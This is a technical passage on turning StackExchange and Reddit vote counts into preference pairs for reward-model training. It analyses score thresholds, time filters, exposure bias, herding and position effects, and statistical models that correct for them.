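Askell and colleagues' rule rounds log2(1 + upvotes) to the nearest integer. The rounded value changes when 1 + upvotes passes 2^1.5 (2.8), 2^2.5 (5.7), 2^3.5 (11.3), 2^4.5 (22.6), 2^5.5 (45.3) and so on, so all upvote counts within each of the ranges 2-4, 5-10, 11-21 and 22-44 round to the same value.

The rule allows a pair of answers with 10 and 11 upvotes, which are in different bins, but excludes a pair with 11 and 21, which are in the same bin. It should do the opposite, because the excluded pair has a higher ratio of upvotes (1.9, compared with 1.1) and a lead that is less likely to arise by chance. If the answers were equally good, the probability of a lead of at least 21 to 11 would be 0.06, compared with 0.50 for at least 11 to 10.

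Two answers always fall in different bins if the ratio of their vote counts is above 2. Below 2, it depends on where the counts lie. Each bin is one unit wide on the log2 scale, so if counts are spread evenly on that scale, the probability that a pair falls in different bins is log2 of its ratio, or 58% for a ratio of 1.5 and 14% for a ratio of 1.1. Thresholding with log bins is therefore a ratio rule with a random element, which a builder can avoid by comparing the unrounded logarithms.

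An accepted answer with 5 upvotes beats an unaccepted one with 10 because acceptance adds a point. The accepted answer gets log2(6) = 2.58, which rounds to 3, plus 1, for a total of 4. The unaccepted answer gets log2(11) = 3.46, which rounds to 3. The label then combines one person's choice with a crowd's votes, and the Bradley-Terry model represents both with a single quality number.

Unlike ratios, log bins work for counts of zero and below, but they put all negative counts in one bin, so -1 and -30 tie.

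### Low, zero and negative scores

Reddit's extra point distorts ratios when counts are low. If A has U upvotes, B has V, and neither has downvotes, the ratio of their displayed scores is (U + 1) / (V + 1). To reach a ratio of 2, A needs at least 2V + 1 upvotes, which is 3 if B has 1 and 21 if B has 10. The extra point thus makes the threshold stricter when there are few votes, but not strict enough. Scores of 4 and 2 pass, yet they represent only 3 upvotes against 1. If each vote were equally likely to go to A or B, A would get at least 3 of the 4 with probability 5/16, or 0.31. For the evidence calculation, a builder should first subtract 1 from every Reddit score. Score differences need no correction because the extra point cancels.

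On StackExchange an answer can have a score of zero, and then the ratio doesn't exist. SHP-2 leaves out such answers, which loses pairs like 40 against 0. Negative scores can push the ratio below 1, as noted above, and it then no longer reflects the size of the lead:

| Scores | Lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and -1 | 11 | -10 |
| 1 and -10 | 11 | -0.1 |
| -2 and -3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| -2 and -20 | 18 | 0.1 |

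Scores of 10 against -1 and 1 against -10 both give a lead of 11, but dividing the higher score by the lower gives ratios of -10 and -0.1. When both scores are negative, raising the higher score widens the lead but lowers the ratio. Taking the absolute value doesn't help, because a threshold of 2 would then keep the first pair and drop the second, even though their leads are equal.

The StackExchange example in Stanford's documentation for SHP-2 has two positive scores, so it doesn't show what the ratio field contains when the signs differ. A draft from the Hugging Face account ChenyuHeidiZhang includes the note "TODO: check if this section holds for stack" in the selection rules, and the published version kept the stated minimum ratio of 1. When either score is zero or negative, requiring a minimum difference between the scores is the simplest choice.

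### Downvotes inside net scores

The evidence calculation uses the number of people who voted, which can't be recovered from a net score. Suppose A has a score of 30 and B has 20. If there are no downvotes, there are 50 votes in total and the probability is 0.10. But the same scores could come from 450 votes, with 130 upvotes and 100 downvotes for A, and 120 upvotes and 100 downvotes for B.

The coin-toss calculation still works if it counts every vote that helps A, meaning upvotes on A and downvotes on B. There are 130 + 100 = 230 of these, and the other 220 votes help B. If the answers were equally good, each of the 450 votes would be equally likely to help either one, and the probability of at least 230 helping A would be about 0.34. The score ratio is also misleading, because it is 1.5 while the upvote ratio is 1.08.

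Net scores make a lead look more certain than it is, especially on questions that divide readers. Reddit used to show separate upvote and downvote counts on comments but removed them, as Daily Dot's *reddit vote count percent like* reported. A builder who has only Reddit's net scores can raise the minimum count or avoid subreddits where people tend to downvote opinions they disagree with.

### Scores that Reddit alters

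Reddit's statements about vote fuzzing are slightly inconsistent. *JSON*, an undated page of Reddit's developer documentation, says that only the upvote and downvote totals are fuzzed and that a post's score is "correct". But in 2016 Reddit said it would keep slightly fuzzing the scores themselves. According to *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation*, Reddit also replaced its score calculation that year, and many scores rose because the old calculation had sometimes artificially lowered them.

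Reddit also removes votes after people have cast them. In June 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said it revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *reddit at 21 huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily* (2026). Two copies of the same thread saved at different times can therefore show different vote counts even if nobody voted in between.

A minimum count protects against small errors in the displayed scores. If each score may be off by one point, 4 against 2 could really be a tie at 3, while 40 against 20 would still have a ratio of at least 39/21, or about 1.86.

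Researchers who sampled scores in Reddit's world news section every four minutes noticed that Reddit had capped post scores until 6 December 2016 (*sticky comment experiment results worldnews.01.31.2017*, 2017). In data captured before that date, the cap would shrink the ratios between the scores of very popular posts. Their observation does not cover comments, which most dataset builders use for pairs.

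### Stanford's experiment with a ratio of 2

In the main published test of a ratio threshold on vote data, from 2023, Stanford trained FLAN-T5-xl, a Google language model with about 3 billion parameters, to predict preferences in the cooking subreddit askculinary, which supplies 45,710 of SHP's training pairs. One version was trained only on pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, with no more than 5 pairs from any post. It was more accurate than the ordinarily trained version on test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, and Stanford saw "no real downsides" above that.

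The experiment applied the ratio threshold and the limit of 5 pairs together, so the limit alone might explain the improvement. Stanford introduced the limit to prevent overfitting, since the same comment appears in many pairs and a model can memorise it. Separating the effects would require training two more models, one with only the ratio threshold and one with only the limit, preferably on equal numbers of pairs.

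The improvement extended to test pairs with ratios below 2, which the filtered training data did not contain, so it seems that a model can learn which of two close answers is ahead from pairs with wider leads. But the test labels came from the same votes as the training labels, so a model that learned to favor whatever attracts early voters, or jokes that cooks enjoy, would have scored well too. The experiment also covers only one subreddit. ChenyuHeidiZhang's draft for SHP-2 repeats the advice to consider a ratio threshold, but has the description of the experiment commented out and includes the note "TODO: train a new model on all data?"

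### What a threshold removes

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher rating, but the Bradley-Terry model also predicts how often that answer should win. A threshold distorts that prediction. Suppose two answers have equal exposure and 50 upvotes in total, and each upvote goes to A with probability 60%. The true quality gap is 0.41 in log-odds. If the builder accepts any lead, A is ahead 90% of the time, B is ahead 6% of the time, and the rest are ties. A therefore wins 94% of the labelled pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 2.8. Even before the builder sets a stricter threshold, this gap is too large, because the label compares vote totals instead of single votes.

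If we add a minimum ratio of 2, the winner needs at least 34 of the 50 upvotes. A reaches 34 about 16% of the time, and B does so 0.006% of the time. B therefore wins about one in 2,700 of the remaining pairs, and the corresponding gap is 7.9. The same threshold applies to both answers, but it removes nearly all of B's wins and only about five in six of A's. This breaks the assumption that whether a pair enters the data does not depend on which answer won. The filter leaves the balance of labels unchanged only when the two answers are exactly equal.

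A ratio threshold on its own also removes near-ties unevenly. Two equally good Reddit comments with 50 upvotes between them reach a displayed ratio of 2 only 1.5% of the time. With 4 upvotes between them, they reach it half the time under SHP's minimum score of 2, because every 3-to-1 split passes. The threshold therefore removes close contests from busy threads, where there are enough votes to show that the answers are about equally good, and keeps many from quiet threads, where the winner was decided by chance.

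Data filtered by a score threshold contain almost no reliable evidence about small quality gaps. A reward model trained on them may rank two similar answers correctly but still give them scores that are much too far apart. Soft labels and margins can keep close pairs in the data without treating them as clear wins. A builder who prefers a cut-off should at least leave the test set unfiltered, because the same threshold would remove the close pairs on which errors are most likely. They should also follow Stanford's recommendation to report accuracy as a curve over score ratios.

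## Allowing for when each answer was posted

Earlier answers usually have higher scores. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange's mathematics site. The earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3% of them, and in 76.4% of those where the scores differed by 5 or more. The longer answer had the higher score in only 52.9%. Requiring a larger score difference therefore doesn't remove the advantage of being early, and on this site it increases the share of pairs that favor the earlier answer.

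Early answers may deserve some of their advantage, since the people who know a subject best may also reply fastest. But in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4 rate about 3.16 million comments on Reddit posts about mental health for relevance, clarity, empathy and four other qualities. Comments from the first half hour got lower ratings than comments from the next half hour, yet the earliest comments under a post got the largest share of its upvotes. A language model's ratings are not the same as readers' preferences, but these results make it hard to attribute the whole advantage to quality.

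### The time filter as an inequality

Stanford's time filter keeps a pair only if the later answer has the higher score. Suppose B appeared first and A later. Write sA and sB for their upvotes minus downvotes, and EA and EB for the numbers of readers who saw them. If A had no more readers than B, and A has the higher score and that score is positive, then

sA / EA ≥ sA / EB > sB / EB.

The left-hand step holds because EA is no larger than EB, and the right-hand step holds because sA is larger than sB. So A earned more net votes per reader. In the invented thread above, the answer from minute 20 has 150 upvotes and the answer from minute 5 has 120. If 4,000 people saw the earlier answer, 3% of them upvoted it. At most 4,000 saw the later one, so at least 3.75% of its readers upvoted it. We can't draw the same conclusion when the earlier answer leads because, as Stanford points out, its extra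 visibility could explain the lead.

Votes per reader only estimate the approval rate, and a one-vote lead may still be due to chance, so the filter doesn't replace a score threshold.

The inequality also fails when both scores are negative, which SHP-2 allows on StackExchange. Suppose the later answer has a score of -1 from 10 readers and the earlier one has -4 from 100 readers. The later answer lost one point per 10 readers and the earlier one lost one per 25, so readers disliked the later answer more. The filter still labels the later answer as preferred, because it had less time to collect downvotes. Requiring the winner to have a positive score avoids this.

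The argument about approval rate requires only that the later answer had no more readers than the earlier one. Treating the label as a fact about the two texts also requires assuming that the later author had not read and improved on the earlier answer, and that nobody edited either text after people voted.

### Whether the later answer had fewer readers

Answer A can end up with more readers than B even though B was posted first. B had readers before A appeared, so A could never overtake it if every later visitor read both. But many visitors read only the top of a page, and the answers there aren't necessarily the oldest. Reddit's default "best" order ranks comments by their ratio of upvotes to downvotes, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, so a new comment can move above an old one.

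Suppose 1,000 people read B before A is posted. A gets a few quick upvotes and moves to the top. Of the next 5,000 visitors, all read A but only half scroll down to B. A ends up with 5,000 readers and B with 3,500. If 2% of readers upvote each answer, A wins by 100 votes to 70, and the time filter accepts the pair although the answers are equally good.

On StackExchange, accepted answers were the clearest exception. Stack Overflow showed the accepted answer first regardless of its score until September 2021, when it began sorting by score alone. The other sites in the network kept the old order unless their users asked for the change. Mathematics and Physics switched, while Super User and Code Review chose to keep accepted answers on top. The accepted answer is often not the earliest one. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) reports that StackExchange questions waited a median of 2.77 hours for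 their first answer and 4.47 hours for the answer that was eventually accepted. If the later answer in a pair is the accepted one and the site showed it first, the premise is doubtful, and dropping the pair is safer.

The rules for tied scores matter too. Ye and colleagues note that Reddit puts the earlier of two tied comments first, which supports the premise. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) reports that StackExchange did the same until August 2009, when it began ordering ties at random.

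On average, early comments seem to get more attention than their age alone would give them. Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrive at a steady rate and upvote a random comment from those already posted. Early comments did better in the simulation, but their advantage was even larger in the real votes. The researchers suggest this is probably because readers look mostly at the top-ranked comments, which tend to be early ones. Search can extend this advantage. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports that Reddit Answers, a generative search feature, disproportionately picks comments that were already prominent in their threads.

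Old questions can keep drawing traffic for years. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) reports that one Stack Overflow question, about sorting a map by its values, has had more than 1.8 million visits. If a question draws steady traffic for ten years, an answer posted one day before another gets only about 0.03% more exposure. Most of the earlier answer's wins over the later one are then fair, but the time filter discards them all. Answers posted years late can still collect votes. *Improving Quality of a Post's Set of Answers in Stack Overflow* (2020) describes a new answer to a ten-year-old question that collected 11 upvotes. But however good such an answer is, it will rarely pass one that has collected votes for a decade, so the filter will rarely keep it.

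### Reading earlier answers and editing old ones

Later authors can read the answers already posted. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) found that after someone pointed out that an answer was obsolete, users added new answers in 33.3% of cases. If a new answer corrects an old one and gets more votes, the label may well be right. But readers may value the new answer for what it adds to the old one. "Use the method above, but change the third line" helps only someone who has just read that method. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it would learn to score such fragments highly. The time filter probably collects more of these fragments than other rules do, because it selects late winners.

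If an answer is edited after people vote on it, the text in the dataset may differ from the text they voted on. For SHP, Stanford required posts to be unedited, but not comments. Edits in response to criticism are uncommon on Stack Overflow. *Towards Better Answers* reports that authors edit only 4.6% of answers after any comments. But authors also edit for other reasons, and they often leave a note.

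In the mathematics data of Spangher and colleagues, the words "added" and "edit" raise the log-odds of the high-scoring label by 2.02 and 1.89. Their Reddit data has equal numbers of high- and low-scoring stories, and edit markers appear in 1,439 of the high-scoring ones and 866 of the low-scoring ones. Popular posts attract more edits, so an edit note is partly a result of the votes that a reward model is supposed to predict. Deleting these notes doesn't restore the version the voters saw. Dropping edited answers fixes more of the problem but also removes many popular answers.

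### What the filter does to the Bradley-Terry model

The time filter keeps only pairs in which the later answer won. Any sign in the text that an answer came later, such as "as others have said", therefore predicts the label, even though a reward model's input doesn't include posting times. A later section covers tests for such signs.

It is possible to calculate how far the filter distorts the quality gap. The derivation that follows is original, not taken from the dataset papers, and it makes three simplifying assumptions:

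- A single vote decides each pair.
- Each answer is equally likely to have come first, whatever its text.
- The earlier answer has an exposure advantage c, which is the logarithm of its number of readers divided by the later answer's.

Let d be the quality gap between answers X and Y. In the count model, the log-odds that the deciding vote goes to X are d + c if X came first and d - c if Y did. The filter keeps X's wins only when X came later, and X then wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(c - d)). It keeps Y's wins only when Y came later, and Y then wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(c + d)). Both orders are equally common, so dividing one probability by the other gives the odds among the retained pairs:

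log-odds that X wins = log[(1 + exp(c + d)) / (1 + exp(c - d))].

If c is 0, this equals d, so the filter does no harm when exposure is equal. Without the filter, X's chance of winning is the average of its chances in the two orders. The table compares the results for a true gap of 1.

| Readers of the earlier answer for each reader of the later one | Share of pairs the filter keeps | Gap with the filter | Gap without it |
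|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 37% | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.80 | 0.36 |

As the earlier answer's exposure advantage grows, the gap with the filter approaches 2d, because X's chance of winning when posted later becomes proportional to exp(d) and Y's to exp(-d). Without the filter, the gap shrinks towards 0, because the earlier answer wins almost regardless of quality.

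The better answer wins more often in both cases, and a larger true gap always gives a larger fitted one, so training on enough of either kind of data should rank answers correctly. However, the sizes of the gaps are wrong in both, and the odds no longer multiply along a chain as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. If the earlier answer has two readers for each reader of the later one, a gap of 1 gives filtered odds of 3.7 to 1. A gap of 2 should then give 13.8 to 1, but it gives 12.4 to 1. Posting delays also differ between pairs, so the filter stretches some gaps more than others.

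The order survives because the derivation assumes that posting order is unrelated to the text. If an answer in X's style is the later of the two with probability q, the filter adds log[q / (1 - q)] to X's log-odds of winning. Suppose X and Y are equally good, but X's style comes later 70% of the time. X then wins 70% of the retained pairs, which looks like a quality gap of 0.85. If the earlier answer has twice as many readers as the later one, X wins 43% of the unfiltered pairs, a gap of -0.27. The filter therefore replaces a bias against late-looking text with a bias about three times as large in its favour. It adds the same 0.85 even when exposure is equal and the unfiltered data have no bias.

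Text varies with posting time. Besides the lower ratings for comments from the first half hour, Ye and colleagues found that empathy and personal resonance rose slightly with posting time. Length may be another example, because a long story takes longer to write. After Fein and colleagues applied their vote and time filters to Reddit stories, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs. The time filter may not be the main cause, since Spangher and colleagues used no such filter and found that high-scoring stories on the same subreddit were 1.30 times as long as low-scoring ones. Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths, but a dataset builder can't do the same for traits they don't think to measure.

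### LitBench's test of the filter

Fein and colleagues tested their procedure by training reward models, based on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. Accuracy levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs in which either story could have been posted first, and at 70% with 1.03 million pairs that passed the time filter. Training on the final LitBench set, which had only 43,827 pairs, gave higher accuracy than either.

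The result favours the time filter, but Fein and colleagues built the test set with the same filter. The later story wins in the test pairs too, so a model that has learned to recognise late stories scores higher. The 5-point gain could also come from cleaner labels, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In the table's example with twice as many readers for the earlier answer, the better answer wins 79% of the filtered pairs and 71% of the unfiltered ones.

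The training sets also differed in other ways. Only the set of 395,000 pairs required at least 10 upvotes per story, and the time-filtered set was 2.6 times as large. Size is the less likely explanation because both models had stopped improving. The model trained on the larger set also strongly preferred longer stories, which could not have helped it on a test set balanced for length.

A fairer test would use pairs of stories posted within a few minutes of each other and keep every pair regardless of which story won. If the time-filtered model lost its advantage on these pairs, it had probably learned to recognise which story was posted later. Fein and colleagues also compared one of their models with human readers, but that model came from the full procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time filter.

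### Time windows

A dataset builder can limit differences in exposure by pairing only answers posted close together, without looking at which answer won. For DialogRPT, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, paired replies posted no more than an hour apart, after finding that early replies attract more votes and responses. Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon (2022), in *Judging a book by its cover*, allowed 30 minutes between Reddit posts. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) allowed 15 minutes between stories, because writers might change their submissions after reading earlier ones.

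How well a window works depends on how fast traffic fades. If the number of new readers halves every h hours, the earlier answer's exposure advantage is

c = log 2 × (delay in hours) / h.

With a half-life of four hours, a one-hour delay gives c = 0.17, and a true quality gap of 1 comes out as 0.99. The bias against a style that comes later 70% of the time falls from 0.27 to 0.07. With a half-life of one hour, the same delay gives c = 0.69, and the window is no better than the two-to-one row of the table. A one-hour window can also be too wide when traffic is rising. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) reports that posts on a Reddit forum for cute animals averaged a score of about 64 if submitted at 6 a.m. and about 93 if at 7 a.m. Those are separate posts rather than comments in one thread, but a comment's audience depends on the traffic to its post.

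Narrow windows leave less data. The study with the 15-minute limit, which also required at least 100 upvotes and 200 to 300 words per story, ended up with 44 prompts. On StackExchange, where the median question waits 2.77 hours for its first answer, a one-hour window would probably drop most pairs. The window can be wider there if the question draws visitors for years. Any window also excludes comparisons between a quick reply and a careful one written the next day, and those might be the most useful for training a reward model.

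### Putting exposure into the model

Another option is to keep every pair and add the exposure advantage to the Bradley-Terry loss, much as sports models add a term for playing at home:

loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected + c) if the earlier answer won,

loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected - c) if the later answer won.

The developer fits c along with the reward model, either as one number or as a function of the delay, and leaves it out when scoring new answers. A win by the later answer then widens the gap more than a win by the earlier one, though both contribute to training. Stoddard also modelled time directly, with a coefficient for each hour of an item's age, and *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) uses posting order and the delay after the question as variables alongside text features.

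The builder can make the same correction by sampling, keeping every pair that the later answer won and a random fraction exp(-c) of the pairs that the earlier answer won. When X came later, its odds of winning are exp(d - c), and keeping only that fraction of Y's wins multiplies those odds by exp(c), which leaves exp(d). The same cancellation happens when X came first. Since the bias cancels within each order, the correction holds even if late answers are written differently from early ones. The time filter overcorrects because it discards all of the earlier answer's wins, and a dataset without any correction keeps too many of them.

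Both methods need a good value for c. In the mathematics data, the earlier answer wins at odds of about 2.06 to 1. If early and late answers are equally good on average, the builder should keep about 49% of the earlier answer's wins. For pairs at least 5 points apart, the odds are 3.24 to 1 and the share falls to 31%, so the builder has to estimate c after setting the score threshold. If early answers are really better, these shares are too low, and the correction penalises good answers for being posted early. A reward model that can detect the difference in quality from the text reduces this problem, because c then accounts for less of the earlier answer's advantage.

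### Counting votes from a common start

The most direct solution is to ignore votes cast before both answers existed. Suppose B collects 40 upvotes in three days, and then A appears. From then on, A gets 30 upvotes and B gets 20. B leads 60 to 30 in total, so a rule that compares totals prefers B, and the time filter drops the pair. If only the votes cast after A appeared are counted, A wins 30 to 20.

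The StackExchange data dump makes this possible, with some limits. According to Burghardt and colleagues, it records the time of each answer to the millisecond, but only the day of each vote. It also records the order of the votes, which answer each one went to, and whether it was an upvote or a downvote, so a builder can reconstruct the scores vote by vote. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) offers a precedent by dividing the votes on StackExchange answers into those before and after a chosen time.

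On the day A is posted, dates alone don't show which of B's votes came before A. Starting the count the next day is safe, but it loses what may be the busiest day of voting. The builder can instead use the order of the votes and start counting immediately after A's first vote, since both answers must have existed by then. The count leaves out that first vote because it always goes to A.

Reddit datasets like SHP record each comment's posting time and final score, but not individual votes. A dataset builder who wants to count only the votes cast after both answers were posted would have to save the scores repeatedly while the thread is active, which is impossible for old threads. Even with complete records, this method gives the two answers equal time but not equal exposure, because the earlier answer already has visible votes and often a higher place on the page.

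## Correcting votes for page position and for earlier votes

Even if a builder counts only votes cast after both answers existed, earlier votes have usually given one answer a higher place on the page and a larger score. The higher place attracts more readers (position bias), and the visible score may sway their votes (herding). Either effect violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that labels are independent, and the assumption in the coin-toss calculation for score thresholds that individual votes are independent.

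A simple urn model shows how much earlier votes could skew a count. Suppose two equally good answers, A and B, each start with one imaginary vote, and each new vote goes to an answer with probability equal to its current share of the votes. After one real vote for A, the next goes to A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. After 50 real votes, all 51 possible splits are equally likely. In 34 of them (67%), one answer has at least twice as many votes as the other, compared with about 1.5% of the time if votes are independent. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because each answer's share settles at a random value instead of approaching one half.

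Real herding is weaker than this, but position effects can be very large. Stoddard compared Hacker News links that had exactly three upvotes when they entered the main ranking, all within 30 minutes of submission. Their starting position depended mostly on which other links were in the ranking at the time. Links that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

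### Experiments with random votes

Good answers attract both early and late votes, so a correlation between the two doesn't prove herding. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), solved this by randomly assigning early votes. Over five months, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on an unnamed news discussion site, giving some an upvote and others a downvote as soon as they appeared, and compared them with untreated comments.

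According to MIT News, the next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. If answers A and B are equally good, and readers become 32% more likely to upvote A but no more likely to upvote B, the next vote goes to A with probability 1.32 / 2.32, or 57%, compared with 67% in the urn. The site ordered comments by time alone, so the extra vote could not move a comment up the page, and the effect is therefore herding without position bias.

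Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed a negative rating and others corrected it, and that the two responses cancelled out in the final ratings. Readers did not correct the false upvotes in this way. The forum post *Meta* quotes the paper as finding that falsely upvoted comments were downvoted about as often as the others. Taylor and his co-authors also found little evidence that an upvote only attracted more generous voters. The share of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least some people changed their opinions. The size of the effect depended on the topic, with positive herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

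*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program voted at random on new posts and comments, delaying some votes by up to an hour, and recorded the scores four days later. Not counting the program's own vote, upvoted posts scored 11.02% higher than untreated ones, and downvoted posts scored 5.15% lower. Upvotes did not significantly raise the average score of comments, although rank-based tests detected a shift. Downvotes lowered the average comment score by 37.4%.

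The comment result matters most here because builders make pairs from comments. If one of two equally good comments gets an arbitrary downvote and loses 37.4% of its score, the score ratio becomes 1 / 0.626, or about 1.6, which is enough to pass the 30% rule of Rosset and colleagues. Individual comments may lose much more or much less, since a few very large scores strongly affect these averages. Reddit also ranks comments by votes, so a downvote may move a comment down to where few readers will see it and correct its score. This might explain why downvotes had a larger effect there than on the site that ordered comments by time.

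### Separating early votes from position on StackExchange

Researchers can study StackExchange without manipulating votes, but its default order puts answers with more votes higher on the page, so score and position change together. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram tried to separate their effects in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019), using data from the network's English, Mathematics and Super User sites.

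One study split each question's voting history at the point where its answers had received 5% of their eventual votes, then estimated how the early votes and the resulting position affected later votes. Ordinary regression would mix these effects with the effect of answer quality, so the study used instrumental variables, which change the suspected cause and affect the outcome only through it. The instruments were the delay between question and answer and the order in which answers arrived. Arriving early gives an answer more time to collect early votes, but the study assumed that it doesn't affect later votes in any other way.

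The calculation first predicts early votes and position from the two timing variables, then predicts later votes from those predictions. Both stages control for the author's reputation.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, with instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
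| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, because good answers get votes both early and later. It understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. The study numbers the top position 1, so a positive coefficient for position would mean that answers lower on the page get more votes. But the researchers interpret a positive coefficient as an advantage for higher answers, so they presumably reversed the scale before fitting.

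The weak point is the assumption that an answer's timing is unrelated to its quality. The instruments fail if experts answer first or if later authors improve on earlier answers. Dev and colleagues control for reputation to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that reputation is not a true measure of expertise. Both instruments also measure how early an answer was posted, so they can separate herding from position only to the extent that delay and order affect the two differently.

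The same study found that an author's gold badges raise the votes on an answer, and that this effect is 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as the ordinary regression estimate. A reward model whose only input is the text cannot account for the votes due to badges.

### Stoddard's model of votes per interval

One way to correct for these effects is to estimate them together with quality and then remove them. Stoddard's full model adds an item's age and current score to the position and quality terms described earlier. For each ten-minute interval,

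expected votes = exp(p + q + a × age + b × log(current score)).

The position term p has one value for each place in the ranking, and exp(p) is a proxy for exposure. Each item has its own quality term q, which doesn't change when the item moves. The coefficient a allows interest to fade with age, and b measures the effect of the displayed score.

As an invented example, suppose A gets 12 votes in an interval at the top of the page, while B gets 8 in a position that half as many readers see. B would have received 16 votes at the top, so the corrected gap is log(16 / 12) = 0.29 in B's favour, whereas the raw gap is log(12 / 8) = 0.41 in A's favour. If b, the exponent on the score, is 0.2, an item with a score of 100 gets 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as many votes as an equally good item with a score of 10 in the same position. The score term therefore keeps a lead growing without any difference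 in quality.

The model can estimate p and q separately because the same item appears in several positions over time. Stoddard tested this on data from MusicLab, an experiment in which listeners chose songs in nine separate "worlds". Eight worlds ranked the songs by downloads and displayed the counts, while the ninth used random orders and hid the counts. A version of the model fitted to the first eight predicted downloads in the ninth very well, though it underestimated them all by roughly the same factor. This error doesn't affect preference pairs because a common factor cancels in the quality gap.

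Separating the effects of position and score was harder on Reddit. In two of the five subreddits, adding the score term produced estimates in which positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. Stoddard dropped the term for those two subreddits, even though it slightly improved predictions, so their quality estimates are not corrected for herding.

The corrected qualities still agreed fairly well with the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in the subreddits. But this applies only to items that received some attention. About 5,000 links reached Hacker News during the study and only 1,500 entered the main ranking, so the model could not estimate the quality of the rest.

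### The order of votes

*Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) uses the order in which votes arrive. Its model, the Chinese Voting Process, has two phases at each step. In the selection phase, a user either writes a new answer or picks an existing one, and each existing answer has a weight of (1 / (1 + rank))^τ. With τ = 1, the top answer is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as the second, and a larger τ makes users favor the top answers more.

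In the voting phase, the user votes up or down on the chosen answer, with

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λ × positive share + μ × negative share + ν × length).

The shares describe the votes already on the answer, and length is relative to the other answers. The coefficients λ and μ apply to a whole community, ν to one question and q to one answer. If most earlier votes are positive, the model assigns a high probability to another upvote, so an upvote changes q only a little, while a downvote changes it much more.

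In their example, one answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, while another gets the same six votes in alternating order. The first answer's estimated quality reaches 0.574 after the upvotes, falls to 0.237 with the first downvote and ends at -0.175. The second ends at -0.166. Both have a net score of 0, but the model ranks the alternating one higher. The difference of 0.009 is too small for a builder to treat as a clear preference.

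Lee and colleagues tested the model on 82 StackExchange forums and on Amazon reviews. On Stack Overflow, the quality estimates followed the sentiment of readers' comments more closely than the displayed ranking did. But the estimate of q doesn't account for the answer's position when people voted. In the model, position affects only which answer users select, and the researchers fit that phase separately.

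### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, add position to the voting phase. Their model is

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D)),

where R is the positive share of the earlier votes, L is relative length and D is the displayed rank. The herding term λR raises the chance of an upvote on an answer that others already like. The position term is β/2 at the top, β/3 in second place and close to zero far down the page. As in the older model, ν varies by question and q by answer. A penalty on the squared size of all the parameters keeps q finite when an answer has only upvotes.

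The second step estimates how people would have voted on the same text at other ranks and with other vote histories. The method calculates the chance of an upvote in each case, then averages these chances according to how often each case occurs across all questions. In a simplified example that ignores herding and length, with q = 0.5 and β = 1, the chance of an upvote is 73% in first place and 70% in second. If both places are equally common, the adjusted value is about 71%, wherever the answer appeared. The full estimate sums these averages over the voting steps.

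The paper's small example isolates the position term. Answers A and B each get three upvotes, but A is always first and B always second. Each answer's first vote is excluded because it has no context, which leaves two votes per answer. The model estimates a quality q of 0.466 for A and 0.486 for B. B scores higher because its votes had less help from position. With this penalty, the best-fitting q equals the total probability that the model assigned to the opposite votes, which is about 0.233 for each of A's two votes and 0.243 for each of B's.

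If q could be read as a Bradley-Terry score, a gap of 0.02 would give B a 50.5% chance of winning. The correction therefore breaks a tie here but provides almost no evidence of a preference. The value of q also depends on the number of votes. An answer with 20 upvotes and no downvotes gets a higher q than one with two upvotes and no downvotes, partly because the penalty reduces its q less. The correction can therefore leave some of the advantage of high exposure in place.

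### Results on 120 StackExchange communities

Liu, Wang and Lee ranked the answers in 120 communities by raw score, by the Chinese Voting Process and by their own method. They compared each ranking with the sentiment of readers' comments and with helpfulness ratings from GPT-4o. Their method beat both alternatives in 74% to 78% of communities, depending on the comparison and the statistic used. The figures for GPT-4o's ratings were 75% and 77.5%.

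One of the statistics is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of answer pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The table gives the average correlation with GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings in five communities.

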